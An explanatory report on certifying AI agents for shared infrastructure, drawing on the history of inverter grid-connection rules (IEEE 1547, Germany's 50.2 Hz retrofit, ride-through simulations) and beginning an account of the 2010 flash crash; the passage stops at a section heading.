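# Certifying AI agents before they connect to power grids, networks and markets

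## AI agents, shared infrastructure and what a certificate covers

Certifying an AI agent for infrastructure means establishing, before it connects, that it will behave acceptably on a system many other people use. The need arises from fairly ordinary requests. A software supplier asks an electricity distribution company to let an agent change voltage settings and operate switches on the local grid. A telephone company considers an agent that would reroute traffic around congested links. A firm applies to a stock exchange to connect an agent that will place orders without a trader confirming them. The infrastructure operator must then decide what proof to demand. A clean record at one site is weak proof because a hundred copies of the same agent may respond to the same event in the same second, which nobody can observe by watching one copy.

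Power engineers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, which convert their power to alternating current. A few inverters do little harm if they switch off when something looks wrong, but a few hundred thousand switching off together can turn a small disturbance into a large one. The rules therefore now require inverters to stay connected through short disturbances. The process for approving inverters for connection to the grid is the main precedent for certifying agents.

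### Terms

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools, with limited human approval of each step. One example is a program that reads the voltage along a power line, runs a calculation and then changes a transformer setting. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. It observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, issues a command or calls a tool, updates its memory and starts again. Errors can build up from one turn of the loop to the next, and some actions cannot be undone. *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (2025), a guest presentation to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also includes continuous learning in its definition. Many agents do not learn continuously, and it is easier to write a certificate for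 those agents.

Control authority is the set of actions an agent can take on the infrastructure without a person approving each one. If an agent may set a battery's output between zero and two megawatts but must ask before opening a switch, it has control authority over the battery but not the switch.

Shared infrastructure is a system in which one participant's actions change conditions for all the others. For example, when a large buyer takes all the cheapest offers on an exchange, later buyers pay more.

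A fleet is all the devices or agents that share a design, model, setting or supplier and so may react alike. For example, fifty thousand home batteries that run one manufacturer's control software are a fleet, even though they have different owners.

Correlated failure means that many units fail together from a common cause, more often than they would if they failed independently. For example, a faulty software update could stop all fifty thousand batteries at six in the evening. The average failure rate does not reveal this risk. Suppose each of a thousand agents fails on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, about one fails on a typical day and the others make up for it. If a single shared flaw causes every failure, the average is still one per day, but all thousand fail together on one day in a thousand and none fail on the other days.

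### The physics that makes a grid shared

Alternating current reverses direction in a regular cycle, repeated 50 or 60 times a second depending on the country. This frequency shows whether supply and demand balance. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators give up some of their energy of motion and slow down, which lowers the frequency; a surplus speeds them up and raises it. *Revised IEEE 1547 Standard for Interconnecting Distributed Energy Resources* (Narang 2018), a tutorial by the chair of the group that revised the standard, notes that frequency is nearly the same across an entire interconnection. Devices hundreds of kilometres apart therefore measure nearly the same frequency at almost the same moment, and if they share a limit at which they trip (disconnect automatically), they can all trip at once.

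Voltage is more local. It depends on the current in nearby lines and transformers, so the solar panels on one street can raise that street's voltage without noticeably affecting voltage in the next town. The exception is a fault, a brief disturbance, usually a short circuit from lightning or a fallen branch, which protective equipment typically clears in a fraction of a second. While it lasts, a fault on a high-voltage transmission line can lower the voltage of distribution grids over a very large area. Narang's tutorial illustrates this with a fault on the 345-kilovolt network in eastern Massachusetts.

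Operators hold reserves against sudden losses. These are power stations, batteries or willing customers that can change their output or consumption within seconds or minutes. Reserves cost money, and operators commonly size them to cover the loss of the largest single unit on the system. Two hundred thousand rooftop inverters of five kilowatts each add up to 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Operators don't plan around the loss of one such inverter, but losing all of them at once could use up the whole reserve. The grid's frequency would then keep falling until automatic relays cut off customers.

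### From a written standard to a working connection

In the United States, a small generator or battery on the local distribution grid (a distributed energy resource) passes through a chain of documents and organisations before it may operate. The chain begins with IEEE 1547, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' interconnection standard, which sets the technical rules a device must meet. About 130 people from industry worked on the 2018 version, and more than 380 joined the ballot. Narang and Ingram (2019), in *Highlights of IEEE Standard 1547-2018*, stress that the standard specifies how a device must perform and leaves the design to the manufacturer. This helps the case for certifying AI agents in the same way, because nobody can yet inspect the design of a large AI model the way an engineer inspects a circuit.

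A companion standard, IEEE 1547.1, sets out how to check the performance. According to *DER Interconnection Standards and Certifications in North America* (2023), a white paper from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, it covers type tests (laboratory tests of sample units that represent every unit of the same design), production tests, commissioning tests and periodic tests. Private laboratories recognised by the US workplace-safety agency then certify the product under UL 1741, which combines the IEEE tests with checks for risks such as injury to people.

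IEEE standards are voluntary and bind nobody until a public body or a utility adopts them. EPRI notes that the authority in charge of connections may adopt all of IEEE 1547, adopt it clause by clause with exceptions, or write different requirements. That authority may be a state utility commission, a municipality or the board of a cooperative. Sometimes it sets requirements before the standard includes them. EPRI reports that California's connection rule, Rule 21, pushed manufacturers to change their equipment and led laboratories to devise tests that IEEE later added to IEEE 1547.1.

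The last steps happen on site. Installers follow the national electrical code, city or county inspectors approve the work, and the utility applies its own connection procedure. A commissioning test checks the installed unit and its settings.

Getting from a revised standard to compliant equipment takes years. IEEE published the revised standard in April 2018 and the matching test procedures in 2020. In July 2019, Narang and Ingram expected compliant inverters around the end of 2020 or in 2021. An AI developer replaces its models several times in that time.

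### Product, organisation and setting

A certificate can cover a product, the organisation that runs it, or the product's behaviour in a given setting. Under UL 1741, a laboratory certifies a product. Aviation regulators also certify a product when they approve an aircraft design, but they separately certify the airline, whose training and maintenance cannot be judged by inspecting the aircraft. A certificate for behaviour in a setting is narrower. It might state that a unit with given settings, on a particular part of a particular grid, will respond to a voltage drop in a specified way.

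Inverter rules already depend heavily on where and how the device is used. IEEE 1547 requires every device to be able to help regulate voltage, but the utility decides whether to switch that function on and which values to use. The standard also has two classes of voltage performance, one for areas with few distributed resources and a more demanding one for areas where they are common or their output swings often. A poor choice of values may make the system unstable, according to a note to the table of permitted values in the tutorial that Narang introduced. Two identical inverters with the same certificate can therefore steady the grid or upset it, depending on their settings.

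The dependence is stronger with agents, because the setting determines what an agent can do. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) connected agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to PSS/E, a widely used grid simulator. The agents had 21 approved functions, such as opening a case, solving it and extracting results, none of which gave them control over a real grid. If those functions were replaced with ones that operate switches, the same model would have a great deal of control, but a test of the model alone would not reveal the difference. For the same reason, Picault and Goubet (2026), who work for the French transmission operator RTE, say in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that a person who runs the grid day to day should not receive, through the agent, the tools that planners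 use to alter the network's structure.

The operational design domain, a useful concept from road-vehicle safety, is the set of conditions under which a system is supposed to work. Al-Refai and colleagues explain that, under the relevant standard, developers should define this domain, detect when the system has left it and have the system fall back to safe behaviour. For a grid agent, the domain would include the range of voltages, the layout of the network and the tools the agent can use. It would also have to include the number of agents from the same fleet already connected, because a response that is harmless from ten agents may be harmful from ten thousand.

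Running a full set of tests for every agent at every substation would be too expensive. The inverter chain avoids this expense by testing the design once in a laboratory and checking only the settings on site. A similar approach seems workable for agents, as long as the laboratory tests cover the conditions the agent will meet. Certifying the organisation is also useful. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites one expert who said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If that is right, a utility could install a thoroughly tested agent and still be unable to explain an accident involving it.

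### What agents do in power systems in 2026

Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 panel at which Vikas Singhvi of EPRI divided a control-room operator's work into making sense of information, deciding and acting. Most documented agents help with the first two or work on planning studies outside the control room.

Planning agents are the easiest to examine because the groups building them publish their methods. *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Santos Xavier and Qiu, 2026), presented at a conference of the US federal energy regulator in July, describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory. A planner describes a question in plain language. The agent writes code that sets up the cases, runs them through a conventional solver, proposes remedies and drafts a report, and a person makes the decision. The presenters rejected letting the AI model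 compute the answer itself, arguing that accuracy matters too much and that the industry would not accept a black box. They also said that the agent has not yet been fairly tested against a human expert.

The evidence from Etingov and Biswas at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is also early. Their agent took a single request and simulated ten seconds of a Texas test system, with a short circuit at five seconds that cleared 0.3 seconds later, then extracted the voltages and frequencies of ten generators. They call the work a proof of concept and did not systematically repeat the runs. At RTE, Picault and Goubet used an agent to check what happens when individual network elements fail, on standard test networks and on real-size French grids. They want explicit human validation for critical actions.

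China Southern Power Grid has gone further towards using agents routinely. The company reports that its planning agent drafted a full report on a distribution network in ten minutes at a July demonstration (China Southern Power Grid, 2026). Li, Liu and Huang (2026), writing in China Energy News, report that the agent has helped diagnose more than ten thousand distribution lines and draft several thousand plans. These are largely the company's own figures.

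Agents that advise staff are used closer to live operation. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, uses agents to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the software, says the agents check more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, flag anomalies and show their evidence, and that human reviewers keep the final say. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that staff tried each of the four agents separately during the pilot before relying on them together. In July 2025, hours after a typhoon came ashore in eastern China, a dispatcher in Jiaxing handled a tripped line with the help of an AI assistant named Qihang. China Daily (2025) describes a system that raises alerts, prepares paperwork and sends out work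 orders while a human dispatcher stays in charge. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), presented in June, describes a tool built by a US national laboratory to help operators interpret control-room alarms.

An AI adviser has no control authority, but its errors can still reach the grid through the people who rely on it. Li and colleagues report that China Southern's AI demand forecasts have fully replaced forecasts based on human experience since 2022. During four days of record demand in May 2026, dispatchers used those forecasts to guide their use of pumped storage, gas turbines and imports from other provinces. If several grid companies bought the same forecasting model, their dispatchers could all make the same mistake at the same time, even though they had approved every step.

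There are few documented cases of agents acting on a live grid. The clearest comes from Xinchang County in Zhejiang province, where the grid company is piloting a dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). On 12 June 2026, strong sunshine sent surplus solar power flowing backwards through the local network. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent responded instantly, ordered hydropower units to halt and automatically changed how five lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow. This suggests that dispatchers did not approve the commands one by one, though Xinhua does not say so outright.

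Li and colleagues write that an agent directing repairs in Guangzhou detects a tripped line within seconds and has cut fault handling from fifteen minutes of human analysis to a one-minute automatic response. They do not specify whether that response includes operating switches or only locating the fault and sending a crew, which would need very different certificates.

Trading agents leave a similar gap. CCPIT's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) is a China Daily article republished by China's trade-promotion council. It describes a plant manager who told an energy system in one sentence to put production first and charge the batteries while power was cheap, and received a complete schedule within seconds. It also reports that an AI trading agent at a battery station in Shandong predicts the gap between peak and off-peak prices with 95 percent accuracy, but does not specify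 whether the agent submits its own bids or a trader still does.

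## How power-grid rules for inverters changed from disconnecting to staying connected

For about a decade, American and German rules required small generators to disconnect from the grid as soon as voltage or frequency moved outside a narrow band. Both countries now expect new ones to stay connected through most disturbances and adjust their output during them. The rules changed because there were so many inverters that disconnecting as required had become dangerous, even though the inverters had passed their tests and worked as intended.

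### Why small generators had to disconnect

At the end of 1999, solar panels, wind turbines and microturbines of many designs were connecting to American grids, and each new design could lead to a dispute over its safety. *Creating Consensus in Grid Modernization* (O'Neil, 2021) describes the three years of negotiation among hundreds of participants that followed. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) led the work, and IEEE published the result in 2003 as the first version of IEEE 1547. The Energy Policy Act made the standard part of national policy in 2005.

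That first version was 16 pages long. *Simulating Distributed Energy Resource Responses to Transmission System-Level Faults* (Kenyon and Mather, 2020) explains that most small generators then were emergency diesel sets at hospitals and data centres, or plants that produced both heat and electricity. Solar panels were expensive and rare. The working group therefore focused on protecting the local distribution grid. Small generators had to disconnect when the grid came under stress, so that the utility's equipment could operate as if they did not exist. The standard also barred them from regulating voltage.

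The voltage rule required a generator to stop supplying power within 0.16 seconds if voltage fell below 50 percent of normal, and within two seconds if it was between 50 and 88 percent. The standard set no minimum time, so a manufacturer could pass the test comfortably by making the device trip immediately.

The haste had good reasons, chiefly the risk of an unintended island. When a branch falls on a line, the utility's circuit breaker may open to cut off the supply. If the rooftop panels beyond the breaker produce about as much power as the houses there consume, that stretch of line can stay live with nobody controlling it. A line worker may then touch a wire that should be dead. The equipment is also at risk, because many breakers close again automatically after a short delay in case the fault has cleared. By then the island's alternating current may be out of step with the main grid's,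 and joining the two can cause a damaging surge. *DER Ride-Through Performance Categories and Trip Settings*, an EPRI training presentation (Boemer and Walling, 2018), lists islands, automatic reclosing and the safety of crews working on live lines among the main concerns of distribution engineers. Generators that try to hold voltage or frequency steady add to the concern because they might help keep an island live.

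Disconnecting did almost no harm compared with these hazards. A 500-kilowatt generator that trips needlessly removes 500 kilowatts from the grid, a loss too small to stand out from ordinary changes in demand.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

German engineers wrote a comparable rule for frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe. According to Döring, a consultant at Ecofys, requirements from 2005 and 2006 obliged generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. A high frequency signals a surplus of power, so disconnecting a generator helps correct it. Even *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, a critical case study by the testing and certification company DNV, treats the rule as appropriate in itself.

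Subsidies then increased solar capacity, and by the middle of 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts, some 70 percent of it on the low-voltage network. The continental European grid had enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. A disturbance on a sunny day could leave a surplus of 3 gigawatts and push the frequency to 50.2 hertz. If 9 gigawatts of solar power switched off in response, the surplus would become a shortage of 6 gigawatts, twice what the reserve could cover.

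Such a frequency was unusual, but Döring notes that Germany reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during the European disturbance of 2006, both before the solar boom. Recovery would also have been difficult, because once the frequency returned to normal, the inverters could all reconnect together, push it back over the limit and switch off again. DNV calls this the yo-yo effect.

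DNV argues that testing a single inverter could not have revealed the problem, and that hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a real device runs against a simulated grid, would have exposed it in advance. The first claim is plainly right, but the second is more doubtful, because somebody would have had to think of including several gigawatts of other inverters with the same limit in the simulated grid. The missing step was to multiply the response of one inverter by the number installed and compare the result with the reserve, which does not require a laboratory. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, later drew the similar general lesson that a single frequency threshold can endanger the whole system if it applies to many units at once.

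Published figures for the size of the problem differ. In 2011 the transmission operators, the solar industry and the government commissioned Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart to investigate. The resulting *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) gives about 315,000 systems in need of a retrofit, with about 9 gigawatts of installed capacity. It counts only systems larger than 10 kilowatts that started up after 1 September 2005. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), also gives 9 gigawatts. Döring, writing after the law had changed, gives about 400,000 systems and a worst case of 14 gigawatts.

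The most likely explanation is that the fleet was still growing. The new settings were voluntary for new systems from April 2011 and became compulsory in January 2012, so installers could keep adding inverters with the old limit for most of a year. The study's schedule of 8,500 to 11,000 retrofits a month for three years gives a total of 306,000 to 396,000, which fits both counts. The 14 gigawatts probably also include small rooftop systems that the retrofit left out, though Döring does not break the figure down. The gigawatt figures are all rated capacity, which solar panels seldom reach at the same time. The conclusion still holds, because half of 9 gigawatts would have exceeded the reserve.

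### From a switch to a slope

The new German rule for low-voltage generators, VDE-AR-N 4105, replaced the single switch-off value with a droop response, in which output changes in proportion to how far the frequency has moved. The text of the retrofit ordinance, as the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry) publishes it, requires inverters to meet clause 5.7.3.3 of that rule. An inverter manual, *Active/Reactive Power Control and LVRT (Optional)*, restates the clause. Between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, a generator must reduce its output by 40 percent per hertz:

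reduction = 0.40 × P × (f − 50.2)

Here f is the frequency in hertz and P is the power the generator was producing when the frequency passed 50.2 Hz. The inverter freezes P at that value, so the slope stays the same throughout the disturbance.

At 50.3 hertz, the frequency is 0.1 hertz above the starting point, so output falls by 0.40 × 0.1, or 4 percent. A fleet producing 9 gigawatts would lose 0.36 gigawatts, whereas under the old rule it would lose all 9. The droop response still reduces the surplus, and it cuts output further only if the surplus persists.

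Many older inverters could not follow a slope, so the engineers found a cheaper substitute. They kept each inverter's on-off switch but gave the inverters different switching values. For inverters with sufficiently fine settings, the ordinance lists eight values, from 50.25 to 50.95 hertz in steps of 0.1, and requires capacity to be spread evenly across the switching values within each transmission operator's area. If all 9 gigawatts used those eight values, each step would remove 1.125 gigawatts. The table compares the gigawatts lost under the three arrangements, assuming full output.

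| Frequency | One threshold at 50.2 Hz | Eight spread thresholds | Droop of 40% per hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3 Hz | 9 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 50.5 Hz | 9 | 3.4 | 1.08 |
| 50.7 Hz | 9 | 5.6 | 1.80 |
| 51.0 Hz | 9 | 9 | 2.88 |

Spreading the thresholds makes plants disconnect in groups as frequency rises towards 51 hertz, instead of all at once. This is cruder than a true droop response, since the whole fleet has disconnected by 51 hertz. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* describes this staged disconnection of old plants as an imitation of droop.

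The spread of settings only works if somebody assigns them. An inverter set to 50.45 hertz is dangerous only when its neighbours all share that setting, so inspecting it alone cannot show whether its setting is safe. According to Netztransparenz's *System Stability Regulation*, a page run by the transmission operators, those operators published a list matching inverters to retrofit solutions, and the distribution companies had to carry out the retrofits.

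The engineers also changed when inverters could reconnect. Inverters with spread thresholds had to wait at least 30 seconds after the frequency returned to their own switching value. Those that followed a slope could reconnect only once the frequency had fallen to 50.05 hertz, and those updated to the new low-voltage rule had to wait a further 60 seconds. Without such conditions, the yo-yo effect could still have occurred after the retrofit.

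### The German retrofit

The System Stability Ordinance came into force on 26 July 2012. BDEW's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012), a notice from the German utility association, explains that the ordinance covered only solar systems above 10 kilowatts because solar made up by far the largest share of generation on the low-voltage network. According to the 2011 study's forecast, about a third of the affected systems, with 4 gigawatts of capacity, would adopt a slope and about two thirds would receive spread thresholds.

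The planners wanted to avoid replacing inverters, and most of the work was installing new software or changing a setting, but it was still slow. The study found that remote maintenance was often possible only for systems well above 100 kilowatts, so an electrician usually had to visit the site. Distribution companies contacted the owners and hired the electricians. Owners had to cooperate and supply details such as serial numbers, and those who refused could lose the guaranteed price for their electricity.

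The study estimated that retrofitting the solar systems would cost between €65 million and €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. This excluded administrative costs for network companies and inverter manufacturers, for which the study gave no figure. It also allowed up to about €2 million for adjusting standby generators to the inverters' new behaviour. Network companies use these generators to supply a section of the low-voltage grid during maintenance. Distribution companies recovered the cost of the retrofit from electricity customers, not system owners, through network charges and the levy that financed renewable energy.

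The deadline for the whole programme was 31 December 2014. In August of that year, pv magazine reported that electricians had upgraded about half of some 400,000 systems. About 90,000 installations of 30 to 100 kilowatts were due to be upgraded by May, and Germany's Renewable Energies Agency blamed the delay on the number of parties involved: network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. Even at the fastest monthly rate in the 2011 plan, upgrading the remaining 200,000 would have taken another 18 months.

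Rooftop solar systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt from the changes, which saved many site visits. Döring says that the study proposed the limit to keep the programme cost-effective. Such an exemption is safe only while the combined output of the exempt units stays well within the grid's reserve. The original rule had also treated each small generator as negligible, and that reasoning failed. This time the planners had at least counted the fleet, and the new rules for new systems stopped the exempt group from growing.

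The investigation also found a second shared threshold. Many wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric stations and combined heat and power plants would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. BMWi puts their combined capacity at 27 gigawatts. This was worse in principle than the solar problem because a low frequency means that supply is short of demand, and every plant that switched off would increase the shortage. In December 2014, the cabinet adopted an amendment requiring the operators of about 21,000 facilities to change their settings.

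Over the following decade, gradually reducing output became the normal requirement. IEA PVPS (2024), the International Energy Agency's research programme on solar power, notes that various countries developed frequency requirements for solar systems over the previous 10 to 15 years. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has steadied the frequency in real disturbances. The article does not identify the disturbances and mostly relays a statement by the solar industry's association, so it is weak evidence of how well the rule performs.

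### How the American rules changed

In the United States, the concern was mostly about voltage. When a transmission fault lowered voltage across a wide area, the 2003 rule allowed every small generator there to disconnect at once. Kenyon and Mather date the growing concern to about 2010. By 2016, California's main grid operator had more than 7,500 megawatts of distributed generation, equal to 15 percent of its highest recorded demand.

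The first response was a 2014 amendment to IEEE 1547, which was mainly a stopgap until the standard could be fully revised. The amendment allowed small generators to regulate voltage and gave them much more freedom to ride through disturbances, meaning to stay connected and behave in a defined way. It did not require them to do either.

California acted before the national standard was revised. Its Rule 21 required solar installations from 9 September 2017 to use "smart inverters" that could support the grid, according to NERC's *Bulk Power System Reliability Perspectives on the Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018* (2023), a guideline from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Hawaii, which had a lot of rooftop solar on small island grids, had a similar rule. Laboratories certified these inverters under Supplement SA of UL 1741. By the time the national revision appeared,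 manufacturers were already selling inverters that could ride through faults, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was impractical.

The 2003 rules required a generator to trip and forbade it to regulate voltage. The full revision of April 2018, which is more than 130 pages long, requires a generator to be able to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances, regulate voltage, provide a droop response to frequency and exchange data through a standard communication interface. The revision also covers the whole installation rather than just the connection equipment, so a generator is no longer allowed to disconnect because one of its own auxiliary pumps or fans cut out.

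In June 2018 IEEE corrected a sign error in the standard's published droop formula, according to the responsible IEEE committee's page. A wrong sign in such a formula can make a device worsen the deviation it is meant to correct. Because one rule covers millions of devices, all products built faithfully to the standard could have shared the error.

Certified products took another five years, about two more than Narang and Ingram had expected. In September 2020 UL added Supplement SB, which refers directly to the matching IEEE test procedures. Manufacturers found inconsistencies in it, so UL published a corrected edition in September 2021. The IEEE committee then warned that states putting the new rules into effect before 1 April 2023 might shut out inverters that were not yet certified. NERC reported that most manufacturers expected to finish certification between March and August 2023. In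 the meantime, they could keep certifying products under the older Supplement SA where the market accepted it.

The national association of state regulators recommended in February 2020 that states adopt the new standard, but NERC expected each state to spend about two years agreeing on settings with utilities, transmission operators and manufacturers.

### Three categories of ride-through

The choice between performance categories was a large part of what regulators had to agree on. Some generators cannot ride through a deep voltage drop. A generator with a heavy spinning rotor may lose synchronism with the grid, and a fuel cell may depend on electric pumps that stall. A single strict rule would have excluded these machines, while one lenient enough for all of them would have left some of the abilities of inverters unused. IEEE 1547-2018 therefore has three categories for voltage disturbances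 and a single frequency requirement for every device.

Boemer and Walling explain the basis for each category. Category I requires what every current technology can reasonably achieve and draws on the German grid code for rotating generators. Category II meets the full needs of the transmission system. Category III comes from the Californian and Hawaiian rules and suits places with many small generators, where the local grid also needs support.

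The table shows how many seconds a generator lasts before it trips, under the default settings and the cautious reading of the standard that Kenyon and Mather used. A generator that "pauses" stops delivering power but stays synchronised with the grid, ready to resume. The standard calls this momentary cessation and requires the generator to restore 80 percent of its earlier current within 0.4 seconds after voltage recovers.

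| Voltage, as a share of normal | 2003 rule | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | at once, or up to 2 s | 1.1 s | 4.3 s | 20 s |
| 60% | at once, or up to 2 s | pauses, trips after 0.16 s | pauses, trips after 0.32 s | 10 s |
| Just under 50% | within 0.16 s | trips at once | pauses, trips after 0.32 s | pauses, trips after 1 s |

The pause in Category III addresses much of the earlier concern about line workers' safety. Very low voltage can be caused by a distant fault that will soon clear or by the utility disconnecting the local line, and the inverter cannot distinguish between them. Pausing keeps it from feeding power into a line that should be dead. The inverter can still resume quickly if the voltage returns, and it trips if the voltage doesn't.

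The revision also kept the requirement to detect an island and shut down within two seconds, which took priority over the requirement to ride through. Boemer and Walling concede that detection may take longer on a limited number of circuits with certain mixes of generators and demand. They suggest that utilities lengthen the delay before breakers reclose, for example to five seconds.

The two goals still conflict. According to NERC, transmission operators want longer trip times and distribution companies want shorter ones, each for reasons of safety or reliability. Many distribution companies also doubt that a limited set of laboratory tests reflects how devices behave in the field. The standard leaves state regulators to balance the two goals by choosing categories and settings.

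### A simulation of the western United States

Kenyon and Mather of NREL estimated how much the choice matters. They modeled the western North American grid on a hot summer afternoon, with 21,184 substations and other connection points and 8,951 megawatts of distributed solar power. Real faults had prompted the work. After one of them, during a 2016 wildfire, nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation stopped, mostly at large plants.

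They began by looking for dangerous places. They simulated 400 faults on major transmission routes and gave each one a score:

score = Σ Δt × max(0, 0.95 − v) × G

Here v is the voltage at a point as a fraction of normal, Δt is the length of a time step and G is the distributed generation at that point in megawatts. The sum runs over every point and every time step. A fault scores highly if it keeps voltage well below 95 percent of normal for a long time in places with many solar panels. They used the results to pick one route in each of Colorado, Arizona and southern California.

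Each fault lasted a tenth of a second and ended with the loss of the faulted line. The researchers then simulated the grid for about 29 seconds. They passed the resulting voltages to detailed models of local distribution lines, each with 50 inverters placed at random. The Californian case used 123 such lines and 6,150 inverters. Each inverter measured its voltage 240 times a second and followed one version of the rules. The researchers fed the inverters' combined output back into the model of the transmission grid.

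The researchers modelled two versions of the 2003 rule because it allowed such a wide range of inverter behaviour. In the pessimistic version, inverters tripped as soon as voltage fell below 88 percent. In the optimistic version, they waited the full two seconds unless voltage fell below 50 percent. The table gives the largest loss of distributed generation in megawatts. For the 2003 rule, it uses the pessimistic version, which the researchers considered closer to real behaviour.

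| Fault location | 2003 rule | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 130 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Arizona | 1,390 | 1,330 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| Southern California | 4,000 | 2,550 | 2,340 | 1,500 |

The rules make a large difference in Southern California but hardly matter in Colorado, where few solar panels are near the fault. The western grid's planners prepare for the sudden loss of two nuclear units at Palo Verde in Arizona, or 2,740 megawatts. Under the 2003 rule, a single fault lasting a tenth of a second could cause a larger loss. In this case, the model of the transmission grid failed to reach a stable solution. Kenyon and Mather caution that such a failure does not prove a real grid would collapse, partly because they left out the automatic schemes that operators use to contain disturbances.

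In the optimistic version, about half of the Californian generation kept running. Those inverters would have complied with the 2003 standard as fully as the ones that tripped at once, so a grid planner could infer very little about the fleet's behavior from certification under that standard.

The new categories performed better in Arizona than the peak figures suggest. When voltage drops, the compressors of home air conditioners stall within a few cycles and then draw heavily on the grid, which can keep voltage low long after the original fault has cleared. In the Arizona case, voltage stayed low for longer than any of the timers allowed. But Category III inverters stayed connected for ten or twenty seconds before they tripped, and the disturbance to the grid's frequency was about 75 percent smaller than in the first simulation, which had used a standard simplified model of solar generation.

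The results for Category III are probably too pessimistic. Generators that stay on help support voltage, which keeps other generators on, but the first run of the models could not account for this effect. When the researchers repeated the calculation for the Californian case with the improved voltages, the inverters returned to full output almost immediately and stayed there. The researchers did not repeat the calculation for Categories I and II.

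There are other reasons to treat the megawatt figures as comparisons and not forecasts. The grid model was fairly old, the simulated inverters followed their settings perfectly, and every inverter in a run was assigned the same category, whereas real fleets mix old and new equipment. Kenyon and Mather state that they were not trying to identify an existing danger in the western grid.

### Which changes mattered, and what delay cost

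The German fix made inverters less alike by spreading out their thresholds so that they would no longer act at the same moment, while the American revision made them more alike by replacing a wide range of permitted responses with a few precise ones. Both could work, because uniformity is harmful only when the shared response adds up to a sudden change in power larger than the reserve. If a million inverters all stay connected, their response is uniform but safe in most disturbances.

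The new rules still set the same limits for many inverters, though these limits are now further from normal conditions. In the first pass of the Californian simulation, about 500 megawatts of Category III generation tripped together when the ten-second timer ran out, and in Arizona nearly half of the total loss came at that moment. A longer timer protects the grid from any disturbance that ends before it expires, but does little to prevent generators from tripping together if the disturbance lasts longer. The German approach of giving inverters different limits might help prevent this.

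The most important change in the American rules seems to have been the addition of a minimum time that an inverter must stay connected before it trips. The old rules set only a maximum, so an inverter required to trip within two seconds could do so at any point in that period. With both limits, a planner can calculate what the fleet will do. To keep the fleet predictable, a utility may adjust trip values only within set ranges. It should also coordinate them with the organisation responsible for the reliability of the regional grid, because a value that suits one neighbourhood may be dangerous across a whole state.

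Getting these rules right at the start would have cost little. The German rule of 2005 needed only a different number, but by 2012 correcting it required hundreds of thousands of site visits. California's requirement for smart inverters applied to new installations, and it came after thousands of megawatts were already in place. NERC expects much of that older equipment, which may trip when its power is needed, to remain for decades. Boemer and Walling note that changing how a small generator behaves after installation is difficult or infeasible in most cases, and they advise regulators to think 30 years ahead when they choose a category and its settings.

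## How financial markets and the internet admit automated participants

An inverter's design must pass laboratory tests before anyone may connect it to the grid. Stock exchanges and the internet have worked with automated participants for decades without equivalent laboratory tests. In markets, the firm that connects a trading algorithm must control it and is responsible for what it does. On the internet, engineers publish criteria for how software should behave, and following them is voluntary.

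### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) summarises the findings of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

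Investors were already nervous about European debt when a trading program began to sell E-Mini contracts quickly and in large numbers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other buyers absorbed the early sales. The program responded to the rising trading volume by sending more sell orders. Buyers then became scarce, first for the E-Mini and soon for individual shares, and prices in both collapsed.

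Trading volume was a poor guide to demand because it includes resales. Suppose a program sells a tenth of the previous minute's volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 1,000 in the next. If the buyers quickly resell those contracts to one another, volume may rise to 20,000, and the program then sells 2,000, even though no new buyers want to hold them.

*The Flash Crash*, a presentation of research using detailed records of E-Mini trades, points to a large, brief excess of long-term sellers over long-term buyers to explain the volatility of 6 May 2010. Opportunistic traders took on the difference, but only at much lower prices. The research finds that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the three days before, trading heavily while holding few contracts at a time. In a survey that June, however, more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers blamed the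 day's volatility mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading.

The two accounts are compatible, because traders who hold few contracts cannot absorb a large sale for long, even if they behave as usual. Neither account involves a malfunction, so a test of the selling program on its own would probably have found that it worked, just as each German inverter correctly switched off at 50.2 hertz.

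### The US market access rule and Knight Capital

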